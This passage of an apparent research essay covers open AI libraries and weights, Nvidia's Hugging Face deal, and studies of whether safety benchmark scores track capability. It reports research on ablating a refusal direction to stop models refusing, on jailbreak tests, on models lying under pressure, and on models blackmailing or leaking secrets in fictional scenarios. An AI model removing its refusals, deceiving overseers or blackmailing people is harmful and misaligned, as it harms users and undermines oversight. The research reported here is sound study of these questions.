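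Koch and Peterson's history ends in 2021. Benchmarks have saturated rapidly since then, and a laboratory cannot stay for long with a test that no longer separates its models from anyone else's. Lock-in to any one benchmark is therefore probably weaker than it was. But laboratories with more computing power keep their advantage on the replacement, and scores on the old test cannot be compared with scores on the new one.

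## Use of open libraries and open model weights

A benchmark lets researchers compare methods, but they still have to build and train models. Open libraries now provide much of the code for building them, and open weights let researchers skip most of the training.

### What automatic differentiation removed

PyTorch automatically computes gradients, the rates at which the error changes as each parameter changes. Researchers used to derive the formulas for these gradients on paper and then program them, and many still did so in the early 2010s.

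A very small network shows the work involved. It takes a number *x*, multiplies it by a parameter *w*₁, applies tanh (a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1) and multiplies the result by a second parameter, *w*₂. The error is the squared difference from the right answer, *y*. By hand, the gradients take four lines:

```
h = tanh(w1 * x)
error = w2 * h - y
grad_w2 = 2 * error * h
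grad_w1 = 2 * error * w2 * (1 - h**2) * x
```

In PyTorch the researcher writes only the error:

```
loss = (w2 * torch.tanh(w1 * x) - y) ** 2
loss.backward()
```

The second line calculates both gradients. To replace tanh with another function, a researcher changes one word here, but in the first version she has to rederive the last line. With 50 layers, the hand-derived formulas become very long, and a wrong sign may produce a network that learns badly without any error message.

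An automatic differentiation library records each basic operation as the program calculates the error. It has a rule for the derivative of each operation, so it can start from the error and work backwards through the record, multiplying the derivatives. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the parameters and usually takes only a few times as long as calculating the error once. Nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network would have taken 60 million runs per training step for AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters.

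The University of Montreal's Theano, from the late 2000s, derived gradients from a researcher's formulas and turned them into fast GPU code. Caffe, from Berkeley in 2013, let users list a network's layers in a text file, but someone had to program the backward calculation for each new type of layer. Google released TensorFlow in 2015. It could spread training over many machines, but at first users had to describe the whole calculation before running any of it. PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2017, records operations while the program runs, so ordinary loops and debugging tools work.

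Researchers switched libraries quickly. Horace He counted papers at leading conferences in 2019 that mentioned TensorFlow or PyTorch. PyTorch appeared in 69% of those at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and in more than 75% of those at ACL, a language conference, though it had been the minority choice a year earlier. Lock-in to a library therefore seems weaker than Arthur's model suggests, at least when the new library is much easier to use and projects last only months.

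The libraries make some ideas easier to test than others, though. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google describe their trouble with capsule networks, an unusual design whose operations did not match the ones that TensorFlow and PyTorch ran fast. For most researchers, however, the libraries saved a lot of time by removing the need to derive gradients by hand. That time can only be saved once, so any compounding has to come from the software that other people build on top of the libraries.

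### What pretrained weights removed

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for the weights. Its paper lists the GPU-hours that training took, so we can compare that compute with what two early projects used when they started from the finished weights.

| LLaMA model | GPU-hours to train from scratch | GPU-hours to fine-tune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
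| 7 billion parameters | 82,432 | 24 (Stanford's Alpaca) | 3,400 |
| 65 billion parameters | 1,022,362 | 24 (University of Washington's Guanaco) | 43,000 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, training the larger model would cost about $2 million, and fine-tuning it (continuing the training on a small set of new examples) would cost about $48. The Stanford team also paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 examples. The training figures leave out failed runs, preliminary experiments and data preparation, so the actual difference is larger.

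The fine-tuned models did not, however, match those produced by expensive training runs. Guanaco scored 99.3% of ChatGPT's level on a small set of questions judged by GPT-4, but its developers warned that such chatbot tests were not trustworthy. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues then showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much more readily than its factual accuracy. Fine-tuning changes a model's behavior cheaply but is a poor way to add abilities that the model did not gain in its original training.

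Guanaco is also a small example of compounding. Ordinary fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter model would have needed more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory. Tim Dettmers and his colleagues developed QLoRA, which compresses the original weights, leaves them fixed and trains only a small set of added parameters. It needed less than 48 gigabytes, little enough to fit on one professional GPU. They tested the method on Meta's weights and published it, so others could fine-tune models with less memory.

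Researchers can inspect a small open model cheaply. Seven billion parameters at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which a good gaming card can hold. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It found a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied refusals. Erasing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers could not run this experiment through a service that returns only text. Interpretability libraries, which help researchers read and change a model's internal activity, have made such experiments easier to program.

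### Weights alone and fully open releases

Most companies that release weights keep the training data and code to themselves. A few groups publish everything, including checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The non-profit EleutherAI released its Pythia models this way in 2023, and the Allen Institute for AI has done the same with its OLMo models since 2024.

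| Question | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Does extra training on legal documents help? | Final weights |
| What inside the model makes it refuse? | Final weights |
| When in training did an ability appear? | Checkpoints |
| Had the model already seen the test questions? | Training data |
| Would different text have made it less biased? | Data and code, and preferably checkpoints |

*Pythia* (Biderman et al., 2023) describes eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same public text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints saved of each. One run of all eight took 136,070 GPU-hours. Biderman and colleagues found that whether a model met a passage early or late in training made little difference to how readily it memorised the passage. They also found that, about 65,000 steps into a run of 143,000, the larger models began to do better on arithmetic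 problems whose numbers appeared often in the training text. A researcher with only the final weights could not have seen when this began or counted how often each number appeared.

For a third experiment, they went back to a checkpoint, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining training text, and repeated the last part of the training. This reduced the measured gender bias. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, repeating the last 7% of the run takes about 2,300 GPU-hours, compared with 33,500 for the whole run. Few universities have the computing power for the whole run, so the checkpoints made the experiment manageable.

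*PolyPythias* (2025) extended the Pythia suite with 45 training runs of the small sizes using different random seeds, so others can check whether a finding about one Pythia model depends on its seed. The Allen Institute built OLMoTrace, which finds phrases in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training text. A user can then see whether the model may have copied a claim and from where.

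Fully open models usually score below the best models with open weights alone, and fewer people use them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that disclosure of training data had declined and that in 2025 models with open weights alone overtook truly open-source ones for the first time. Many researchers evidently want the strongest model they can modify, which leaves fewer people working on the questions in the lower half of the table.

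### Studies that put a number on open software and weights

The best-known valuation is *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They collected records of the open packages that companies use in their products and websites, estimated from each package's length how long programmers would take to rewrite it, and multiplied that time by typical wages. Writing all the packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses, the cost would be $8.8 trillion.

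These two figures are close to the *S* and *F* of the fixed-cost model, the cost of building a tool once for everybody and the cost to each team of building its own. The second is about 2,100 times the first. Companies would not lose that much if the software disappeared, because many would buy a commercial substitute, share the work or do without. The estimate ranges from $2.6 trillion with Indian wages to $13.2 trillion with American ones. It covers commercial use of all kinds of software, with no separate figure for machine learning research. It also values the existing stock, so we cannot tell from it whether the next package adds more or less than the last. Hoffmann and his colleagues also found that 5% of the developers created 96% of the value to users, so the supply depends on few people.

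There is causal evidence, but on outcomes other than research. Nagle studied a 2012 French policy that directed government agencies to favour open software. Compared with similar countries, France then gained nearly 600,000 contributions to open projects a year, and 9% to 18% more new technology start-ups. Daniel Rock used Google's surprise release of TensorFlow as a natural experiment and found that companies employing more people with AI skills quickly gained market value. Investors apparently expected the free library to make those workers more valuable. But share prices do not measure discoveries, and investors' enthusiasm for AI was also rising for other reasons.

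In *Igniting Innovation* (2024), Daniel Yue and Nagle studied Meta's transfer of PyTorch to the non-profit Linux Foundation in September 2022. Meta's contributions fell, while those from outside makers of complementary products, such as chips, rose. Companies that only used PyTorch did not contribute more. Chipmakers seem to have been more willing to contribute to a shared library once a potential rival no longer controlled it. The study covers only one library, and Meta may have timed the transfer to fit an existing plan to contribute less.

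Most of the evidence on model families consists of usage counts. Google claimed 70,000 variants of Gemma in May 2025, and Alibaba claimed 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models that September. The *State of AI Report 2025* found that Qwen accounted for over 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face each month, while the share built on Llama had fallen from about half to 15% within a year. Wired reported that hundreds of papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference used Qwen. These counts show which family researchers pick, but not what they would have done without it. Most would presumably have picked another, as they did when they left Llama.

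*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, 2025) comes closer to measuring cumulative work. It traces which of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descended from which others, and some of the resulting family trees are many generations deep. Long lines of descent suggest compounding, but a descendant isn't always an improvement, since many people upload the same model in a compressed format. The models' written descriptions also tended to get shorter from one generation to the next, which makes each generation a little harder to build on.

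### What open weights cannot supply

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This delay hardly matters for research on how language models store facts, but it matters a lot for research on whether the most capable systems can deceive their supervisors, because open models may not yet have that ability. Outside researchers then need access to the closed model, which its owner can refuse.

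The strongest open models are also too large for many laboratories to run. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, these would fill at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The download is free, but a student with one GPU has to work on a smaller model and hope that the results also hold for larger ones.

Companies can also stop releasing weights. Much of this research built on Meta's Llama, but Fortune (2026) now lists Meta among the "closed-source AI heavyweights". Governments could restrict releases too. In July 2026 Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia, Hugging Face and others published a letter against broad restrictions on open weights in the United States. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, the signatories conceded that developers have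 less control over a model once its weights are public, but wanted targeted safeguards instead of general limits. Existing copies would survive a ban or a change of strategy, but they would gradually become outdated.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores most of these files and maintains Transformers, a free library that can download and run a model in a few lines of code. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models.

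The price is about 86 times the company's annual revenue, which Fortune (2026) had reported a week earlier as roughly $150 million. According to the same article, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor. Huang says that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, approached him about the sale. The founders and staff will all stay, according to DW.

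Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models. Some of its biggest customers are designing their own chips, and Fortune reports that Nvidia sees open models as a future source of revenue. An owner that profits whenever people run open models will pay for some of the hosting and maintenance that users would not pay for. OpenAI had no such commercial stake in Gym and neglected it.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, continue to support rival chips and clouds, and never require Nvidia hardware. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports critics' worry that Nvidia could keep every promise and still arrange for models to run fastest on its own chips. It adds that rival chipmakers, who use the site to test and distribute their work, may rely on it less. The PyTorch study gives this worry some support, since chipmakers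 contributed more to PyTorch after control passed to a neutral body, whereas this sale gives control of Hugging Face to a chipmaker. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia will also see which models and datasets are becoming popular.

Nvidia could not recall weights that people have already downloaded under an open licence, and another site could host them. Moving would still be inconvenient, because many programs fetch models by their Hugging Face names and users look for new ones there. This lock-in could keep people on the site even if the service became somewhat worse. Closure is also possible. Meta bought Papers With Code, the catalogue that Koch and colleagues used to count datasets, in 2019 and shut it down in 2025.

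The US Department of Justice has since asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people quoted in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials have also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised continued access in that case too. Such inquiries often end without a lawsuit.

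Huang resigned on 11 November 2026, before the sale had closed. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Delangue called it a "really sad day" and said Hugging Face would fight for open AI "harder than ever". The promises Nvidia itself made matter more now that Huang has resigned. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these promises, lists three from Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator: the platform stays open, users can upload and download what they choose, and other chipmakers keep their support. It traces the pledge never to require Nvidia hardware only to Huang's personal account, but Nvidia's corporate blog also published it.

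The parties expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027. Inside the Suits proposes checking a year later whether people can still upload, download and run a model built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms.

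## Whether safety benchmark scores follow general capability

Open weights and shared testing code let a single group run dozens of tests on the same few dozen models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* to find out whether the scores that AI safety researchers try to raise would have gone up anyway as models improved. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined followed general capability closely.

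The finding matters for returns to research because a field usually counts better scores as output. Suppose a company trains a larger model every year and does no safety research. Its score on a safety benchmark that follows general capability would still rise, and anyone who credited the gain to the field's small safety budget would think that safety research was very productive.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens. Readers treat a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it, companies report rising scores in order to look responsible, and applicants describe capability work in terms that appeal to grantmakers. They do not estimate how common each is.

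### From a table of scores to a correlation

The study covered 26 open chat models from eight developers. Ren and colleagues first scored each model on 12 capability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They rescaled each test's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models, which stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating the rest.

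They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model. The value of this sum, called the first principal component, is each model's capability score. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single number can summarise most of the table. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

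The last step compares the capability score with each safety score, reversed where necessary so that higher always means safer. An invented example with four models and two capability tests shows the arithmetic.

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.70 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.32 | 35 | 60 |
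| C | 60 | 20 | −0.06 | 33 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 2.08 | 50 | 50 |

Model A is 1.34 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 1.07 below average in maths. Because scores on the two tests rise together, the tests get equal weights of about 0.707. A's capability score is therefore 0.707 × (−1.34 − 1.07) = −1.70.

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Ranking by truthfulness instead of capability swaps only B and C, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Ranking by resistance to flattery swaps only A and D, putting A first and D last, so Σ*d*² is 18 and the correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8.

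Four models are far too few for a real study, since four of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation of at least 0.8 by chance. With 26 independent models, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond about ±0.39. The actual models are not fully independent, because eight of them are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

Ren and colleagues write their correlations as percentages, so 81.2% means 0.812. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission exams, and report an average of 67.5% between pairs of their own capability tests. They call anything below 40% low. They also compared the safety scores with training compute, which they could obtain or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. This check does not depend on their choice of capability tests.

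### Which scores rise and which fall

The table gives the results for chat models on ten of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Picks the true answer over a common misconception | 81.2% | 83.1% |
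| MT-Bench | Gives chat answers that a judge rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Withholds harmful answers despite trick prompts | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not fill gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
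| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

A developer could raise the first five scores just by training a bigger model. GPQA and QuALITY are exams that count as safety benchmarks only because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

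The negative figures mean more capable models did worse. Stronger chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, may follow capability, while scores on tests of propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave, may not. They add that nobody should rely on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

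WMDP scores correlate with general capability as strongly as QuALITY scores do, but negatively, because a model that knows more biology also knows more of the dangerous parts. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing, since a company can't improve its score by building a larger model. But a strong negative correlation still means that the score is closely related to capability.

Some of the weaker correlations with capability depend on which models are tested or how they are scored. For ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation is −37.3% in chat models and +30.8% in base models, though the chat-model figure could be due to chance. On TruthfulQA, the correlation between capability and truthfulness fell from 81.2% to 32.8% when chat models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

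### Why two measures of calibration disagree

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. There are two common ways to measure this, and they gave almost opposite results. Across chat models, accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score and only 20.1% with root mean square calibration error, with both measures reversed so that higher is better. (These figures use accuracy on MMLU in place of the capability score, so they are not strictly comparable with the table above.)

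The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If *c* is the confidence and *p* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part measures miscalibration, and its square root is the calibration error. The second part, called refinement, shrinks as *p* approaches 1, so a model can reduce it just by getting more answers right. Two hypothetical models show the effect.

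| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in every answer | 60% | 80% |
| Answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Miscalibration, (*p* − *c*)² | 0 | 0.01 |
| Refinement, *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 |

X is perfectly calibrated and Y is not, yet Y has a much better Brier score because it is right more often. Among models that differ widely in accuracy, the refinement part of the score far outweighs the calibration part. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing ways of recalibrating a single model, because its accuracy stays roughly the same.

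Calibration error is the better choice across models, but it is not always independent of accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, its correlation with accuracy was 47.9%, above the 40% cutoff Ren and colleagues set for a low correlation.

### Four limits on the inference

A safety benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability can still be useful. A model has to recognise a dangerous request before it can refuse it for the right reason, and recognition probably improves with general ability. *Safetywashing* mostly advises safety researchers to spend their time on something else if a property improves with scale anyway. That is a reason to stop optimising the score, but developers might still want to measure it in case a later model breaks the pattern. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which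 general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A score that follows capability may suit that purpose well and still be poor evidence that a model is safe.

A low correlation with general capability does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models, but a rank correlation does not show this because it ignores the size of the differences between scores.

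The sample also includes only models from 2024 or earlier, and it leaves out closed models because outsiders could not obtain the probabilities that some of the tests need. Ren and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT-4o in an appendix, but only to compare its capability score with those of the other models.

The most important limit for judging safety research is that the correlation compares different models, whereas a safety method usually changes one model. If a new training method cuts the share of jailbreaks that succeed against a model from 60% to 10% and leaves its MMLU score unchanged, that is progress whatever the correlation across the 26 models. Likewise, if a method raises a model's TruthfulQA score without raising its general capability, the 81.2% correlation is no objection to the method.

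Researchers could therefore keep using capability-linked benchmarks if they always held the model fixed. Ren and colleagues reply that such norms erode once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used a metric that adjusted for general accuracy, but later work dropped it. BBQ's questions with clear answers were meant only as a control. Scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with general capability, but Google DeepMind has reported them as a safety result. However, researchers who study how models detect unfamiliar inputs commonly hold the model fixed. These examples are too few to show how often the norm fails.

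### Whether to work on goals that improve with capability

Some researchers would work on alignment, getting a system to do what its operators intend, even if scores on every alignment benchmark followed general capability perfectly. *Safetywashing* lists their reasons under the heading of "dubious" intuitive arguments. One is that a system in an unfamiliar situation may keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, and good performance on ordinary questions is little evidence that it will avoid this. A simpler argument for scalable oversight is that people will need some form of it to supervise systems that can outthink them. For instance, a reviewer who cannot follow a program cannot tell whether the system that wrote it added a subtle flaw on purpose.

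One concern is that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model to satisfy human preferences also trains it to be cleverer. Many of those preferences concern business tasks such as completing code and summarising documents. Developers also need better feedback than ordinary annotators can give to keep improving their strongest models, so oversight research may remove an obstacle to capability. Ren and colleagues observe that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" for methods that improve mathematical reasoning. They also list possible substitutes, including lie detectors and programs that flag unusual behaviour.

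The disagreement is mainly about what extra safety research would change. If companies will solve a problem because their products need the solution, safety researchers may add little by working on it. But a solution that arrives after the first dangerous system is too late, and a correlation across existing models does not show whether the solution will come first. The study also covered only models whose answers people could check, so its results do not show that oversight will improve by itself once people cannot check them.

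Ren and colleagues argue that if dangerous failures will persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. This is a good reply about the benchmarks, though not about the goals. MT-Bench would then be a poor measure of alignment even if alignment deserved the effort. Their forum post, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, advises people to "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale". Based on the 2024 figures, sycophancy and jailbreaks would be among those problems.

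### Evidence from newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the whole design on newer models, but several have tested parts of it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model for its belief and then asking again under pressure to say something else. An answer that contradicts the stated belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief was true. Models trained with more compute were more accurate but not reliably more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used a similar measure and found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was accurate 86.46% of the time but scored 68.99% for honesty. Its honesty score was higher, at 74.24%, with extended reasoning switched off.

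*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined a model is to take harmful actions when it can use tools. It used ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, as a measure of general capability. The Pearson correlation between these ratings and its safety scores was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the models most prone to harmful actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet also rated highly but was much less prone. About a year earlier, *Safetywashing* had treated the same site, under its earlier name, as an alignment benchmark, with a capabilities correlation of 62.1%.

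The most detailed update is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for language-model agents. Its capability measure averages MMLU and GPQA, so GPQA has also moved from safety benchmark to capability measure. In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether each was unsafe. The correlation with capability depends on how researchers score the same answers.

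| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the official score | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model correctly passes. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right in 52.7% of its warnings. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69, which is higher than that of five of the 21 models with usable results.

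The correlation between safety scores and capability depends as much on which models are tested as on which score is used. Wang and colleagues found a correlation between specificity and MMLU of 0.85 for the first nine models they tested and 0.16 for 20. They also tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but the correlation was +0.07 among the 19 models added later and −0.16 among all 40. These results are too uncertain to show that the relationship has changed, but they suggest that a negative correlation from 26 models in 2024 may not hold for later ones.

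Among models from the same developer, capability and safety were sometimes positively and sometimes negatively correlated. Across developers, models with similar capability scores could behave very differently, and among the more capable ones the share of decisions without blackmail or leaking ranged from 1% to 100%. Developers' training choices may explain part of this, although Wang and colleagues warn that their comparison is not causal. If so, general progress alone does not determine how a model behaves, and safety work can influence it.

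### What a safety benchmark should measure

Another of the four benchmarks, AgentHarm, tests an agent on harmful tasks and scores how much of each it completes. A model that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models by this measure. It was the smallest of Meta's models in the comparison and had the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to do them, and the main score doesn't distinguish the two.

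*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capability benchmark describes how well a model performs, whereas a safety benchmark judges how much harm it could do. GPT-5 writes better and knows more than GPT-2, released in 2019, but may be less safe because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

Refusal rates can hide this difference. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) says that they are the usual measure of safety, and that newer work also gives credit for helpful answers, such as explaining a refusal. Suppose 1,000 people ask each of two models for weapon instructions. The old model answers everyone with nonsense, while the new one refuses 990 people and gives the other ten instructions that work. The new model's refusal rate is 99% and the old model's is 0%, but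 only the new model has done any harm.

If safety meant only the absence of harm, the weakest model would always score best, and the score would not help a developer train the next one. It seems better to report separately how much harm a model could do and how readily it does harm. WMDP is meant to measure the first, and the jailbreak tests the second.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that few measure harm in a way that would support such a judgement. By their count, 166 rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the scale. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 test a single exchange, although many real harms develop over a longer conversation. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as trends more than exact measurements.

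One remedy the paper proposes is to multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of request by how often people make that request. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and hateful ones (95.1%). In a collection of real conversations, about 500 queries per million concerned self-harm and 1,400 were hateful, so the model would answer about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful ones per million queries. For violent and sexual content, the formula gives about 1,500 and 9,000 per million, but the paper prints 11,500 and 1,200.

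This approach conflicts with the advice in *Safetywashing* to design benchmarks that are independent of capability. A benchmark tied to real harm may correlate closely with capability, positively or negatively, because ability affects how much damage a model's answers can do. Rejecting every such benchmark could exclude some of the most relevant ones. But a measure of total harm also depends on the model's users as well as its behaviour. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from poor replies to American teenagers who described suicide attempts that had led to injury. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model. Most of that gap came from an assumption that ChatGPT has 59% of the relevant users and Claude 3%, so OpenAI's figure would fall if it lost users,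 even if its model became no safer.

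## Whether work on safety benchmarks builds on itself

A new safety method can improve one model but do little for the field if nobody can compare it with later methods. Work on a safety benchmark builds on itself when later papers test on the same benchmark, their methods beat earlier ones on equally capable models, and other people confirm the gains. Equal capability matters because scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* rise as models become more capable. Without outside checks, a field can spend years refining methods that never worked.

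### Running other people's benchmarks

Researchers can only reuse a benchmark if they can run it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could run each benchmark they could find on jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and hallucination (false statements presented as fact) in language models. They covered the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, found 31 benchmark papers and compared them with 382 other papers on the same topics.

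Two doctoral researchers separately followed each repository's instructions on a server with four GPUs, and gave up if the code did not run after four hours. The testing took more than 220 hours. When their results differed, the study used the better one. The results below are converted from percentages to numbers of papers.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Example code ran without changes | 12 |
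| Example code ran after changes | 9 |
| Example code did not run | 3 |
| No public code to run | 7 |

The study's headline figure is that 39% of repositories ran unmodified, but this divides the first row by all 31 papers, including the seven with no code. Of the 24 papers with code, half had code that ran as published, which is still a low rate for resources meant to be reused. Only 16% of the 31 papers had flawless installation guides. When the code worked, setting it up and running it took about two hours on average. The most common faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that did not exist on the user's computer.

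Benchmark makers published a repository for 87% of their papers, compared with 44% for the other papers, and updated their code more often. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement over the two years in whether the code ran, but only two benchmarks came from the first half-year and three from the last, so a change would have been hard to detect.

Adoption of a benchmark by other researchers, measured mainly by citations per day, had a correlation of 0.71 with the h-index of the paper's most prominent author (an author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each). Papers with runnable code also drew more citations than papers with no accessible code. Automated scores for code quality had no significant correlation with adoption, and prominent authors did not write noticeably better code.

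Chu and colleagues do not claim that fame causes adoption, since prominent researchers may also design better benchmarks. Citations also don't show that anyone ran the benchmark. But the results suggest that benchmark makers gain something from code that works and little from code that is easy to maintain, so they will probably put too little work into making it maintainable.

### How local repairs make scores incomparable

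When a benchmark doesn't run, each user repairs it privately. OpenAI's Python library, which programs use to send questions to the company's models, changed its commands in version 1.0, and older code stopped working. Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 21 used this library, and six of those either didn't specify a version or mixed old and new commands. One of the two testers fixed the resulting failures by rewriting the commands according to OpenAI's instructions, while the other added code to translate the old commands or altered the library itself.

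Both repairs worked, but a small difference between repairs can change a score. Suppose a benchmark sends 200 harmful requests to a model, and 40 fail because of a connection fault. Laboratory A's repair counts a failed request as a refusal, while laboratory B's repair sends it again. If the model gives a harmful answer to a quarter of the requests it receives, A records 40 harmful answers, or 20%, and B records 50, or 25%. If A then publishes a useless defence and compares its score with B's score for the undefended model, the defence will seem to have removed a fifth of the harmful answers.

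This example is invented, and Chu and colleagues did not measure how much the testers' repairs changed any score. Readers would struggle to notice any change in scores, because papers rarely describe such repairs. Specifying the library version takes one line and would have prevented most of these failures, at least until the old version stopped working.

Jailbreak testing had a more basic problem. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, complained in February that organisations were testing against different sets of attacks, often without defining them explicitly. The organisations' results could therefore differ even if all their code ran correctly.

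### Adversarial robustness in image recognition

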